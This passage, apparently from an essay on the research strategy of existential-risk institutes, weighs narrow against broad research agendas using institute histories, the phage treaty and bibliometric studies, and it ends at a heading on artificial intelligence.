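Narrow institutes have trouble meeting Thoma's condition. A centre that has hired eight virologists and built its reputation on pandemics cannot switch to studying nuclear war when somebody finds a promising question there. Specialised institutes may therefore divide a field well when they open but badly ten years later. FHI could change subject more easily because its contracts were short.

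All these models leave open which subjects a real field should divide itself among.

### One hazard each, and the gaps between them

Research centres already tend to focus on a single threat, such as climate change or nuclear war, and only a handful take on several, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). That handful includes CSER and the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), which the physicist Daniel Holz founded at the University of Chicago. XLab's students have studied how to deter a nuclear-armed Iran, the climate after a nuclear war, the use of waste water to monitor pandemics, and deception by AI systems.

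The people who run these two centres doubt that a field could cover existential risk by giving each hazard to a different institute. S. M. Amadae, CSER's director, told Physics Today that one measure may protect against several threats, since many of them would cause food shortages. An institute that studied only one of these threats might count only part of the benefits of storing food and conclude that it was not worth the money. Holz said that the dangers of AI usually involve AI "plus something else", such as the command of nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation.

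The number of possible connections between hazards grows quickly as hazards are added, and ten hazards form forty-five pairs. If every institute studies one hazard, no single institute covers the whole of any pair. Most pairs probably don't matter much, but someone has to study them to find out which ones do.

Defenders of narrow institutes can reply that studying the connections between hazards is also a specialism. On this view, CSER and XLab specialise in those connections, and the field needs a few centres like them and many that concentrate on one hazard. This is a good reply, and it fits the present spread of institutes. But defenders who make it concede that the field cannot consist entirely of narrow institutes. The broad centres' job is also harder than it seems, because their staff must know enough about each hazard to judge the specialists' work.

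In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) raised a similar worry about dividing research on a single hazard. Some critics wanted researchers to stop discussing distant dangers from AI and study present ones instead. Price replied that governments would have to regulate both, and that decisions made now may restrict later options. He accepted that time and money are limited, but thought this favoured a "joined-up approach, to reduce the risk of inefficient specialisation". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where he was academic director from 2016 to 2021, deliberately covered both.

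Price's reasons suggest a test for how to divide subjects between institutes, although he was not discussing that question. Two subjects belong together if the same laws govern them or if a decision about one limits the options for the other. Present and future risks from AI easily pass this test. Asteroids and engineered viruses mostly fail it, so separate institutes could study them without losing much.

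A strict division of subjects between institutes is also fragile, because institutes can close, as FHI and GPI both have. If only one institute studies a subject, its closure can end most of that work, and its staff may have nowhere to continue. A second institute on the same subject can carry on the work if the first closes, even though it looks like duplication while both are open.

### Advice that everybody follows

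Nobody assigns hazards to institutes, so founders have to work out where they are most needed. A common method is to ask how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how much progress extra work would bring. FHI and GPI both counted neglect in a subject's favour. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommended the same three criteria to people who study dangers from AI. They warned, however, that the criteria are meant for decisions "on the margin", about where one more person should go, and are not a suitable guide for whole research communities, influential thinkers or grantmakers.

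Suppose a field has forty researchers, of whom thirty-six study hazard A and four study hazard B. Each of the thirty-six correctly calculates that one more person would achieve more on B than on A. If one or two of them move, the field improves. But each calculation covers only a single move, and if all thirty-six act on it, nobody is left studying A and the field is worse off than before.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika roughly rated twelve research problems in AI safety and placed transparency, the study of how AI models work internally, among the least neglected. A new researcher could reasonably choose another problem for that reason, but a foundation that stopped funding transparency because of it could quickly make the rating false. Hendrycks and Mazeika also thought that people give neglectedness too much weight because it is easier to estimate than importance or tractability, and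 that they drop a problem as soon as they see someone else working on it. People should multiply the three criteria, so a crowded problem can still be the best choice if it is important and tractable enough.

Kitcher's prize-seekers avoid overshooting because they move one at a time and can see where the others have gone. Institutes cannot do this so easily. A founder planning a new centre can read what other institutes have published, but those papers reflect hiring decisions made several years earlier. Two founders who notice the same gap at the same time may both hire staff on five-year contracts to fill it, and discover the overlap when neither can change course. A public list of who is working on what, including the posts institutes intend to fill as well as the papers they have written, would make it easier for institutes to respond to each other.

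Such a list would also help with very unlikely hazards. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. No small institute can follow this rule for every hazard, and a director may sensibly decide that a one-in-a-million danger deserves none of her six posts. If every director decides the same, nobody will study that danger. One person in the field may be enough, but each director has a reason to leave the work to another institute.

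### Shared funders and shared premises

Several institutes are less likely than one to overlook a serious hazard, provided they choose what to study with some independence. Suppose each of five institutes has a one-in-two chance of overlooking a particular hazard. If they choose independently, the chance that all five overlook it is one in 32. If they all take their list of hazards from the same source, the chance is one in two, the same as with a single institute. Real institutes fall somewhere between these extremes, and the case for narrow institutes depends heavily on how independently they choose.

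Funding can make institutes' choices more alike. Currie argues that when science depends on a few centralised funders, they support less diverse work and prefer large projects. In existential risk research, the same few people and organisations appear in several places. One of XLab's funders is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit started by Max Tegmark, who wrote with Bostrom on the risk of cosmic disasters. Open Philanthropy's grants let FHI expand. These links do not show that any funder chose an institute's topics, or that most of the field's money comes from people who agree with each other.

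The early institutes drew funding from sources as varied as the European Union and a reinsurance company. The scattered effort that FHI's staff complained of may have helped the field as a whole, because it led people to study things that a funder devoted to existential risk might never have chosen.

A single large funder could also be the solution. Kitcher asked his readers to imagine a philosopher-monarch who could assign every scientist to a theory, and a foundation that supports most of a field's institutes has some of that power. It can see all their plans, pay a laboratory to take up a line of research that self-interested scientists would neglect, and refuse to fund a sixth centre on the same hazard. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* suggests that funding bodies could coordinate research topics in this way. However, if the foundation overlooks something, all its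 institutes may overlook it too.

Varied funding will not help if every institute works from the same premises. In the earlier example, five institutes that all rank hazards by the chance of extinction will all put the pathogen ahead of the harvest failure. Even with five different funders, they may divide the work on the pathogen into vaccines, laboratory safety, surveillance, treaties and protective equipment, and leave nobody studying the harvests. To them this would look like a thorough division of labour, because they would check for gaps using the same ranking that led them to neglect the harvests.

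The fourth position therefore requires some of what pluralists want, but across the field rather than within each institute. At least a few institutes have to start from different definitions of what makes a disaster worth studying. A funder that wants this has to support some people whose priorities seem wrong to it, for the same reason that Kitcher's chemists needed somebody to build toy models.

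## What narrowing did for other young fields

The four positions rest on claims about how research develops, and most of the support for them has come from argument and invented numbers. Other sciences also had to decide how narrowly to focus when they were young. Their histories and large studies of published papers give some evidence on whether focus makes research cumulative.

### Seven viruses and one bacterium

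Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. In the early 1940s a few researchers, led by the physicist Max Delbrück, began using them to study heredity, partly because phages multiply so fast that an experiment takes hours instead of months. Until 1944, most of these researchers worked with viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. This made it almost impossible to build up comparable results, according to the memoir of Delbrück in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Suppose one laboratory reported that infected bacteria burst after 20 minutes, and another that they burst after 40. Nobody could tell whether one laboratory had made a mistake or the two viruses behaved differently.

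Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infected the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. According to an encyclopedia article on Bionity, the treaty also called for standard experimental conditions, which made it easier for laboratories to repeat one another's work. If two laboratories disagreed about T2, at least one had made an error or done something differently, and they could find out which. Researchers could also start from earlier measurements without redoing them. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used T2, which other laboratories had been studying for years, in their 1952 experiment that helped persuade biologists that genes consist of DNA.

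This is a good example of cumulative research, but the treaty was not the only cause. The group's best-known early result came in 1943, a year before the treaty, when Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria investigated why some bacteria survive an attack by phages. If contact with the virus made them resistant, separate cultures should contain about the same number of survivors. If resistance came from chance mutations, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutation ten generations before the attack leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while a mutation one generation before leaves two. They did vary widely. The National Academies memoir calls their paper a landmark because it provided the first real evidence that bacteria inherit traits through genes. Two close collaborators had managed this without a field-wide agreement. Delbrück was also a persuasive recruiter, and the group taught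 a yearly summer course from 1945, so the history cannot separate the treaty's effect from those of other changes made at about the same time.

The treaty restricted researchers' materials but left them free to choose their questions. Researchers on existential risk could do something similar with scenarios. Suppose three groups estimate that one, two and four billion people would starve after a nuclear war. If each group has imagined a different war, comparing their figures reveals little. If they all start from the same amount of soot in the same season, an agronomist and an economist can trace their disagreement to a particular assumption, such as whether governments would ban food exports, without leaving their own disciplines. A field can therefore make its work more cumulative by narrowing its materials while keeping a broad range of disciplines.

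### What the seven viruses could not show

T1 to T7 all multiply as soon as they infect a bacterium, and then burst it. Many other phages can lie dormant in the cell until something triggers them to multiply. While they are dormant, the cell copies their genes along with its own each time it divides. Biologists call this dormancy lysogeny, and nobody could have discovered it by studying only the seven treaty phages.

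André Lwoff and his colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris studied dormant phages, viruses that infect bacteria, using a different bacterium. Around 1950 they followed single cells through many divisions and showed that the cells carried the virus without releasing any. They then found that ultraviolet light activated the virus and made the bacteria burst. Work on dormant phages at the same institute later helped François Jacob and Jacques Monod explain how cells switch genes on and off.

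The treaty was probably not the only reason Delbrück's circle neglected lysogeny, since Delbrück doubted that it was real and might have avoided it anyway. But shared materials make a mistaken doubt harder to correct, because nobody in the group comes across the contrary evidence. The neglect lasted only a few years because a laboratory in Paris, outside the agreement, was already working on the problem. This supports the fourth position, that institutes make up for one another's omissions. The Paris group could do so because it had the people and money to pursue a subject that a leading figure elsewhere distrusted.

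### Safe choices in biomedicine

One group's success can't show whether narrowing usually helps. Studies of millions of papers can look for a general pattern, if there is a way to measure research choices by computer. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) treated biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, with two molecules linked when the same paper mentions both, for example because a drug binds to a protein. A paper is cautious if it covers molecules that already have many links or are close together in the network, and risky if it connects molecules that are far apart.

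Ball reports in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that Rzhetsky's team studied research strategies using papers published between 1976 and 2010. The team described each strategy with five parameters, such as how strongly researchers prefer well-connected molecules, and judged it by how many experiments it would need to find a given share of the links known today. Researchers mostly explored the neighbourhood of important molecules, and this preference grew stronger over the years. When the team tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer, the efficient ones became riskier with time. The team concluded that cautious choices slow discovery, especially in mature fields.

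The finding is more favourable to focus in young fields. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine (*Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015) that concentrating on a small part of the network "works for new fields", because many experiments there have a high chance of revealing a new connection.

An invented example shows why the advantage fades. Suppose an important molecule might interact with any of 20 others, and actually interacts with ten. Researchers test pairs at random and publish only their successes, so they often repeat failures but never successes. On average, the first interaction takes two experiments to find and the last takes eleven. Finding all ten takes about 39 experiments, but would take about 19 if researchers published their failures too. Some of the inefficiency that seems to come from focus therefore comes from unpublished failures,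 and the study found that publishing more failed experiments would speed up discovery.

Other work on biomedicine found both benefits and drawbacks to concentration. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists accumulate discoveries faster when the facts involved are already close together in the citation network, which fits the claim that people build most quickly on work near their own. But it also warned that early discoveries were steering later ones, when an unbiased choice might have led elsewhere. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* measured how much this can leave out, using research on yeast. By 1995, the midpoint of the growth of one network of protein interactions, researchers had included 390 genes. That was 40% fewer than the roughly 655 they would have included if they had made the same number of discoveries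 each year in random order, because they had learned more about familiar genes instead.

The measure has limits. Ball points out that a paper can be valuable without adding a link, for example by explaining how a known drug works. The test of efficiency also counts only links that somebody eventually found, so it doesn't measure how well a strategy reaches parts of biology that are still unexplored. Two Stanford researchers who had no part in the study raised further doubts in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli said that scientists might have had good scientific reasons for choosing cautious experiments, and that observing their choices cannot rule this out. John Ioannidis thought that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes be worth more than innovation.

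Rzhetsky's study comes closest of the large studies to measuring narrowness, because it records how widely researchers spread across topics. Its findings transfer poorly to a few dozen people studying existential risk. Rzhetsky recommends concentrating in new fields because the easy discoveries are still there to make, but a new field can lack easy discoveries. Researchers on existential risk also often don't get an answer to their questions, whereas a biochemist who tests an interaction does.

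### Separate teams on the same claim

Papers that build on one another are worth little if the early ones are wrong. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined which scientific communities produce reliable results. They compared 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene with the results of a programme of automated experiments on thousands of chemicals. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction. With only two possible directions, a claim has about an even chance of passing by luck.

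Claims that rested on a single paper had a success rate of about 60%, which is 19% above the rate expected by chance. For claims with about seven supporting papers on average, the rate was 45.5% above chance. So it helps when several papers address the same claim, but 89% of the claims appeared in only one.

Danchev and colleagues then looked at 2,493 claims with more than one supporting paper, and measured how far the papers shared authors, methods and references. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people write most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those for claims from the least centralised. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have a 52% chance. The odds were about six times as high for claims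 whose papers had the most independent authors as for those with the least independent, and the same was true of methods. Claims studied only by a centralised community were about as likely to replicate as claims from a single paper, even when they had wide support in the literature.

Pairs of papers that shared authors also reached the same conclusion suspiciously often, 98.9% of the time compared with 88.9% for pairs that shared none.

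The study cannot show that independence caused the better results. Outside laboratories may prefer to work on effects already known to be strong, and strong effects would replicate well whoever studied them. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which partly addresses this problem. They also accepted that repeated collaboration makes people more productive, so breaking up established teams would reduce productivity.

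Centralisation is different from focusing on a few questions. Every community in this analysis focused on a single claim, and the reliable ones had several separate teams working on it. This suggests having independent researchers work on a shared question, which is harder for an institute whose members all talk every day. GPI's debate on fanaticism came close to this arrangement, because philosophers outside the institute criticised and repaired arguments made inside it.

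A small field can do little of this kind of checking. Thirty researchers in teams of three make ten teams, so if every important claim needs three independent teams, the field can examine only three claims at a time. Existential risk research also has nothing like the automated experiments that the study used as an outside standard. Separate teams could still compare their arguments and estimates, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

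### When a field has too many papers

Advocates of breadth might also cite evidence that concentrated attention makes a science stagnate. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines what happens when a field publishes more papers each year, using data on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014 across 241 subjects.

Chu and Evans expected new ideas to fare badly for two reasons. Readers with too much to read rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors tie their work to the famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also crowd one another out, which Chu and Evans compared to sand falling on a pile. When grains fall one at a time, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, they cause many small avalanches that interfere with one another.

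The results fit these expectations. The ranking of the fifty most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields than in small ones. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which is high when later authors cite a new paper without citing the older work it drew on.

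| Papers published in a field per year | Share that disrupted earlier work more than they developed it | Share in the most disruptive 5% of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Fields usually grow as they get older, so the apparent effect of size could be an effect of age. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after controlling for time. A tenfold rise in annual papers increased the correlation between rankings by about as much as fifteen more years of age. However, they could not directly rule out that small, new fields explore several directions until they settle on a fruitful set of texts, which then makes growth possible. If so, a stable set of famous papers is partly a sign of success.

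The study measures field size and provides almost no evidence on whether a small field should be broad or narrow. Members of a field that publishes 150 documents a year have about three a week to read, so overload cannot be the main reason for their habits. Researchers on existential risk already cite their founding texts heavily, although their field is far smaller than any in the table. Publishing fewer and deeper papers, as Chu and Evans suggest for large fields, would probably not help.

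### Experiments with small groups

A field of a few dozen people is closer in size to the group of volunteers in an experiment than to all of biomedicine. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to solve difficult statistical problems. The researchers controlled who could see whose work. Groups whose networks passed information less efficiently consistently found better solutions, as Zollman's simulations had suggested they might.

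But *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems*, which reports an experiment with 1,620 people, found that having a few central members helped groups when the problem called for exploration. Its explanation is that central people act as a bottleneck and stop everyone else from influencing one another directly. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since in both experiments groups did better when something slowed the spread of early answers. Still, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, describe the earlier research on this subject as contradictory and the debate over the best network as longstanding.

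In these experiments, everyone works on the same problem and can tell when a solution improves on the last one. The experiments test how people working on a shared question should communicate, so their results are useful to a director who has already chosen to focus, but not to one who is still deciding.

### Histories of the fields that survived

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which covers the period that matters most to a founder, when a field has few people and an uncertain future. His cases included bioethics, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. He found that funders had already tried most of the obvious ways of building an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these often worked. GPI and FHI both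 used several of them. But a workshop can serve a narrow field as well as a broad one, so the finding does little to settle how broad a programme should be.

Case studies also overrepresent fields that survived, and adding more cases will not correct this, because fields that fail leave few records and hardly anyone writes their histories. Suppose that 80 of 100 young fields begin with a few shared questions and 20 begin with many, and that a tenth of each kind survive. Eight of the ten survivors will have begun with focus, so a historian who studies only the survivors may conclude that focus helped, although it made no difference. The story of the phage group is subject to the same bias. People tell it because Delbrück, Luria and Hershey later won a Nobel Prize, and a group that agreed to work on the same seven viruses and found them unhelpful would be forgotten.

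Plans to study early science more systematically start from similar examples. *Studying early stage science research program introduction* proposes to test a hypothesis about how new sciences develop, and begins with Luigi Galvani's 1780 discovery of what he called animal electricity in dissected frogs, and the invention of the battery that followed. To learn whether Galvani's way of working was good, a researcher would also need to know about people in the 1780s who worked the same way and discovered nothing.

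Large databases can reduce this bias, because they include papers from fields that later disappeared. Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, used the terms that appear together in papers to trace how fields descend from one another. They found that fields typically became more cohesive after they emerged, and later renewed their ideas by branching or merging. A field's density, which is roughly how tightly its terms connect, correlated with its short-term survival. This correlation is the nearest thing to evidence that young fields benefit from becoming more cohesive, but a field may become cohesive because it is attracting people for other reasons. A later study, *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, concluded that the best ways to grow a new field "remain unclear".

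### Two closures at Oxford

FHI searched widely and GPI concentrated, both at the same university, but their closures may not show which strategy works better. According to FHI's staff, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg's history describes a clash between a fast-moving institute and the slow rules around it. He recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the rest of the university. This is the institute's own account, and the faculty might tell it differently.

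Breadth may have made these problems worse. A philosophy faculty is an unusual place for specialists in biological risk or machine learning, and philosophers may have found it hard to judge the quality of their work. But Sandberg describes the conflict as being about administration and trust, and a narrow institute that wanted to hire quickly and spend freely could have fallen out with the faculty in the same way.

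Much less is known about why GPI closed in July 2025. In 2024, after FHI had gone, one commentator attributed GPI's survival to its academic legibility, meaning that other academics could easily see what it did and why it counted as research. Legibility did not keep the institute open, though it may have helped GPI's researchers find other posts, as its founders had hoped.

Two more organisations make it even harder to blame either strategy. CSER, which is broad, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which concentrates on one subject, both continued, so one organisation of each kind closed and one of each kind carried on. The two that closed both belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In these four cases, the host explains the outcome better than the research strategy does, though four cases are far too few to establish that the host was the cause.

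Survival is also a poor measure of whether research was cumulative. An institute can close after raising questions that others pursue for decades, or stay open for decades while nobody uses its results. FHI lasted more than eighteen years and GPI about seven, but this does not show that searching widely produced better research. A better measure would be whether philosophers and economists who never worked at GPI keep building on its papers. It is too early to tell, because GPI closed little more than a year ago and academic journals often take years to publish an article.

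## Which subjects and disciplines have been left out

Advocates of breadth warn that a field that starts with a few questions will leave out important subjects. Existential risk research is now old enough for that warning to be tested. In July 2025, Jehn and colleagues published the first systematic review of the field's literature, showing which subjects researchers took up and when, and which they have hardly studied.

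### Sorting 3,437 documents

The team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. They found 3,437. Many were irrelevant, because people also write about existential risks to a patient or an industry.

Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. For example, a paper on volcanic winters and one on nuclear winters might both cite a study of soot and a study of crop failure, while a paper on AI shares only one reference with the volcanic paper, Bostrom's 2002 article. A simple count gives the first pair a score of two and the second pair a score of one, which exaggerates how close the AI paper is to the volcanic paper, since nearly everyone in the field cites Bostrom.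 The team therefore gave each shared reference less weight the more often documents in the collection cited it. If five documents cite the soot study, four cite the crop study and 500 cite Bostrom, the two papers on winters score 1/5 + 1/4, or 0.45, while the volcanic and AI papers score 1/500, or 0.002.

A computer program then grouped the documents into clusters, and the team discarded the clusters that most of its members thought irrelevant. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: the field's foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. AI had the most documents, with climate change close behind. About half of the original documents shared too few references with the rest to join any cluster, so the team looked through those by hand.

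The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Its total size is less certain because it depends on the catalogue. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found only 455 documents on existential risk and 131 on global catastrophic risk in the Scopus database. The Web of Science database had 244 and 76. But the Scopus results also rose steeply from about 2010, so the growth is better established than the totals.

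### A philosophical core, then food

Until about 2010, most documents dealt with foundations or governance. The field began with a narrow set of rather philosophical discussions and slowly branched out into more specific topics. Since about 2010, each cluster's share has stayed fairly stable, apart from a steady decline in governance, the arrival of food security in 2015 and a jump in work on pandemics in 2020.

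Two papers started the work on food. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce compared the cost of different ways to feed people if a catastrophe killed crops or blocked the sun, and Seth Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues mapped ways to make the food supply more resilient. Most of the cluster's later papers build on these two. They cover protein from microbes, food from leaves, fat made from petroleum and islands that might serve as refuges. A small group wrote most of them, and broadened the field by concentrating on a new subject.

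This history gives some support to starting narrow. According to Jehn and colleagues, the field's founding texts directly inspired the work on food, so an early core of general argument gave later specialists a reason to begin. But when Bostrom wrote in 2002, scientists had been discussing nuclear winter for decades, and the threat to harvests was already known. If one of the field's first few researchers had been an agronomist, the work on food might have begun ten years earlier, or it might have failed for lack of colleagues and money. Knowing the order in which the field took up its subjects is not enough to tell whether another order would have worked better.

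Jehn and colleagues add that research on degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less, diversified in the same way. One of them, John-Oliver Engler, had led a review of that field. The parallel suggests that young fields commonly broaden, but it is weak evidence about whether they should begin narrow, because both fields survived and nobody has compared them with fields that began broad.

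Growth alone can also make a field look broader. Suppose each paper has a one in twenty chance of being about food, from the first year onwards. In a year with 10 papers, there is a 60% chance that none of them is about food. In a year with 150, the chance is less than one in 2,000. Food would then look like a new subject even though researchers' interests had not changed. This does not explain the work that began in 2015, which has identifiable founders, but it may explain some of the smaller changes.

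The founders' interests have also lasted. Transhumanism still has its own cluster, while nuclear war has none. Jehn and colleagues say that transhumanism does not directly concern the understanding or management of catastrophes, and they attribute its cluster partly to early researchers' ties to the movement. Cremer and Kemp criticised the movement's influence on the field.

### Work that never uses the terms

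Nuclear war is missing partly because Jehn and colleagues searched for the keywords "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", which are much newer than research on nuclear war. They list several relevant studies that their search probably missed. In 2019, Coupe and colleagues simulated the climate after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and in 2022 Xia and colleagues used the results to estimate the effects on food. The list also includes research on food shocks at the University of Helsinki and an economist's paper on catastrophic climate change. The search even missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because the paper uses neither term.

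The review also undercounts AI research, but for a different reason. Much of the technical work appears on online forums, and an earlier attempt to collect it found only a small fraction in academic publications. Sundaram and Mani point out that some of the field's work circulates only as informal Google documents. We can't tell from these figures whether the review undercounts AI or nuclear war more.

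Jehn and colleagues recommend that researchers use the term "global catastrophic risk" for the field, since hardly anyone uses it in another sense, and coin narrower terms for particular subjects. One recent example is "global catastrophic food failure", a shortfall of at least 5% in the world's food over a period of years. Such terms make work easier to find, but work by a soil scientist who hasn't heard of them will remain as hard to find as before. An institute that wants to know what others have done therefore also has to search under the names that other disciplines use.

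### Missing here or missing everywhere

Jehn and colleagues name four large subjects that are absent or nearly absent from the existential risk literature, though researchers in other fields study all four.

| Subject | Literature on existential and global catastrophic risk | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | a few scattered papers | decades of work on its effects on climate and food |
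| Asteroids and comets | almost nothing | decades of work, which suggests that a large impact is unlikely any time soon |
| Ecosystem collapse | a few isolated studies | a large research community |
| War between great powers | no paper devoted to it | work in political science and international relations |

Leaving out asteroids probably does the least harm, since research on how to feed people after a super-eruption or a nuclear winter would also help after an impact. Sundaram and Mani also cite a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that asteroids, volcanoes and space weather have little potential to cause human extinction. An institute concerned only with extinction has a good reason to leave these hazards to astronomers and geologists.

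The neglect of ecosystem collapse is harder to excuse. Jehn and colleagues found ecosystem collapse surprisingly under-researched as a global catastrophe, given how likely and how large its consequences could be. More than twenty years ago, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* observed that people paid some attention to the loss of biodiversity, but that the cost of a possible collapse of the global ecosystem "seems to have been generally neglected". *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) does include ecological collapse among its six subjects, along with near-Earth asteroids.

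When many researchers outside the field already study a subject, the missing work is often connecting their results to a global catastrophe. An ecologist may know how fast a region is losing its insects, and an agronomist how much harvests depend on them, while nobody estimates how many people would go hungry if several regions lost their insects at once. An institute could fill this gap without repeating the ecology by hiring one or two people who understand both subjects and can ask questions that specialists in either one have no reason to ask. Within the field, Jehn and colleagues similarly recommend regular workshops between clusters and shared methods, so that people who assess AI risks could borrow from climate research.

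### Risks on nobody's list

Finding gaps in a literature requires a list of the subjects it ought to cover. *What could go wrong?* collects several such lists, including one from Sepasspour, who reviewed 31 books and 7 reports and found that the global catastrophic risks authors mention most often were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and super-eruptions. Checking a literature against this list cannot reveal that it has left out a risk the list does not include.

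*What could go wrong?* describes a horizon scan for overlooked risks that Dal Prá and colleagues ran in 2024. Thirty-two scientists submitted global issues that they thought too few people had noticed, then narrowed an initial 96 to the 15 that most of them considered the most important. Three of these explicitly involve AI: its use in nuclear weapons systems, its use in an arms race over biological weapons, and its power to make true and false reports hard to tell apart. Five stem from climate change or attempts to counter it, including extreme heat across the tropics and a possible weakening of the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon. Others include satellite collisions that fill low orbits with debris, the destruction of a port or other hub on which world trade depends, and governments too indebted and distrusted to cope with a disaster.

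Few of the fifteen subjects belong to one discipline. A group that studied weak governments would need economists and political scientists, and might never estimate the probability of any particular catastrophe. Few of the subjects are completely new, either. Climate scientists, for instance, already study heat and the oceans. The scan's list is more useful as a set of connections that catastrophe researchers have neglected than as a list of new subjects.

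Voting can miss neglected risks, because the only specialist who understands a danger can be outvoted by colleagues who have never heard of it. The voters were also not a random sample of scientists. Jehn, Constantin Arnscheidt and Luke Kemp took part in both the scan and the bibliometric review, so the two are not fully independent. Tähtinen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by drawing on 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts, but they ended with 153 possible crises, from nuclear accidents to poor broadband access, far more than a small institute could study.

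Definitions can also exclude risks. Sundaram and Mani note that a widely accepted definition of global catastrophic biological risks requires a "sudden" disaster. People at CSER, where both work, have asked whether chronic diseases that spread from person to person could also reach a catastrophic scale. A researcher who applied the definition strictly would reject that question before looking at any evidence.

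### Where the researchers come from

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the publications in the bibliometric review. Sundaram and Mani found a similar share, 64.8%, in Scopus. Authors in other European countries appeared on 38.8% of the publications, those in South and Southeast Asia on 3.6%, those in South America on 3.4% and those in Africa on 1.1%. Sundaram and Mani searched only English-language literature, so these figures probably understate what people elsewhere have written. But they found no institution in Asia or Africa that explicitly focuses on global catastrophic or existential risk.

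Where researchers live can influence what they study. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who work in New Zealand, have examined how islands would fare after a nuclear winter, including how a country that imports its fuel would keep its farms running. This question matters to islanders, and researchers in Oxford or Chicago had less reason to think of it. Countries that import most of their food probably face questions of their own that few people in the field are in a position to notice.

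A few people also write much of the literature. Baum and Denkenberger have published the most, and many of the other prolific authors work on food security. The ten most prolific are all men, as are about three-quarters of all the authors, judging by first names. Jehn and colleagues think this imbalance stems partly from the disciplines the field grew out of, such as philosophy and some of the sciences. Only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology come close to equal numbers of men and women, so adding disciplines could change both who does the research and what it covers.

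The review recommends drawing more on disciplines such as ecology, international relations, public health and system dynamics, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another over time. GPI, too, was late to add psychology. The review also suggests regional research centres, mentoring, conferences outside Britain and America, and perhaps a journal for the field. A journal would give scattered authors a common place to publish, but the team is less sure about this idea because the field may be too small to support one, and its members might make more connections by publishing in the journals of other disciplines.

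### What happened in 2020

Small fields can lose subjects. The field's output of documents fell in 2020, although the output of science as a whole did not. Work on pandemics increased that year, while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned from other risks to COVID-19, some in academic papers and others in work outside academia. A study of the life sciences also found a rapid rise in papers on COVID-19 and a decline in all other topics.

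A field with few people on each subject is vulnerable to such a shift. If three people work on super-eruptions and two of them spend a year advising a government on face masks, their subject loses most of its workforce for that year. A large discipline could send two people with little effect on its research.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the team counted documents and did not track whether individual researchers changed subjects. Most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" loosely to mean a grave danger, so some of the increase may come from newcomers who borrowed the phrase. Papers often take a year or more to write and publish, so a fall within 2020 was surprisingly fast.

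If researchers did move to pandemic work, many were probably right to, because they had relevant skills that were needed more for a real pandemic than for a hypothetical eruption. The literature also recovered, passing 150 documents by 2023. Researchers can return to their old subjects after an emergency if someone has kept their posts open.

### The pull of artificial intelligence

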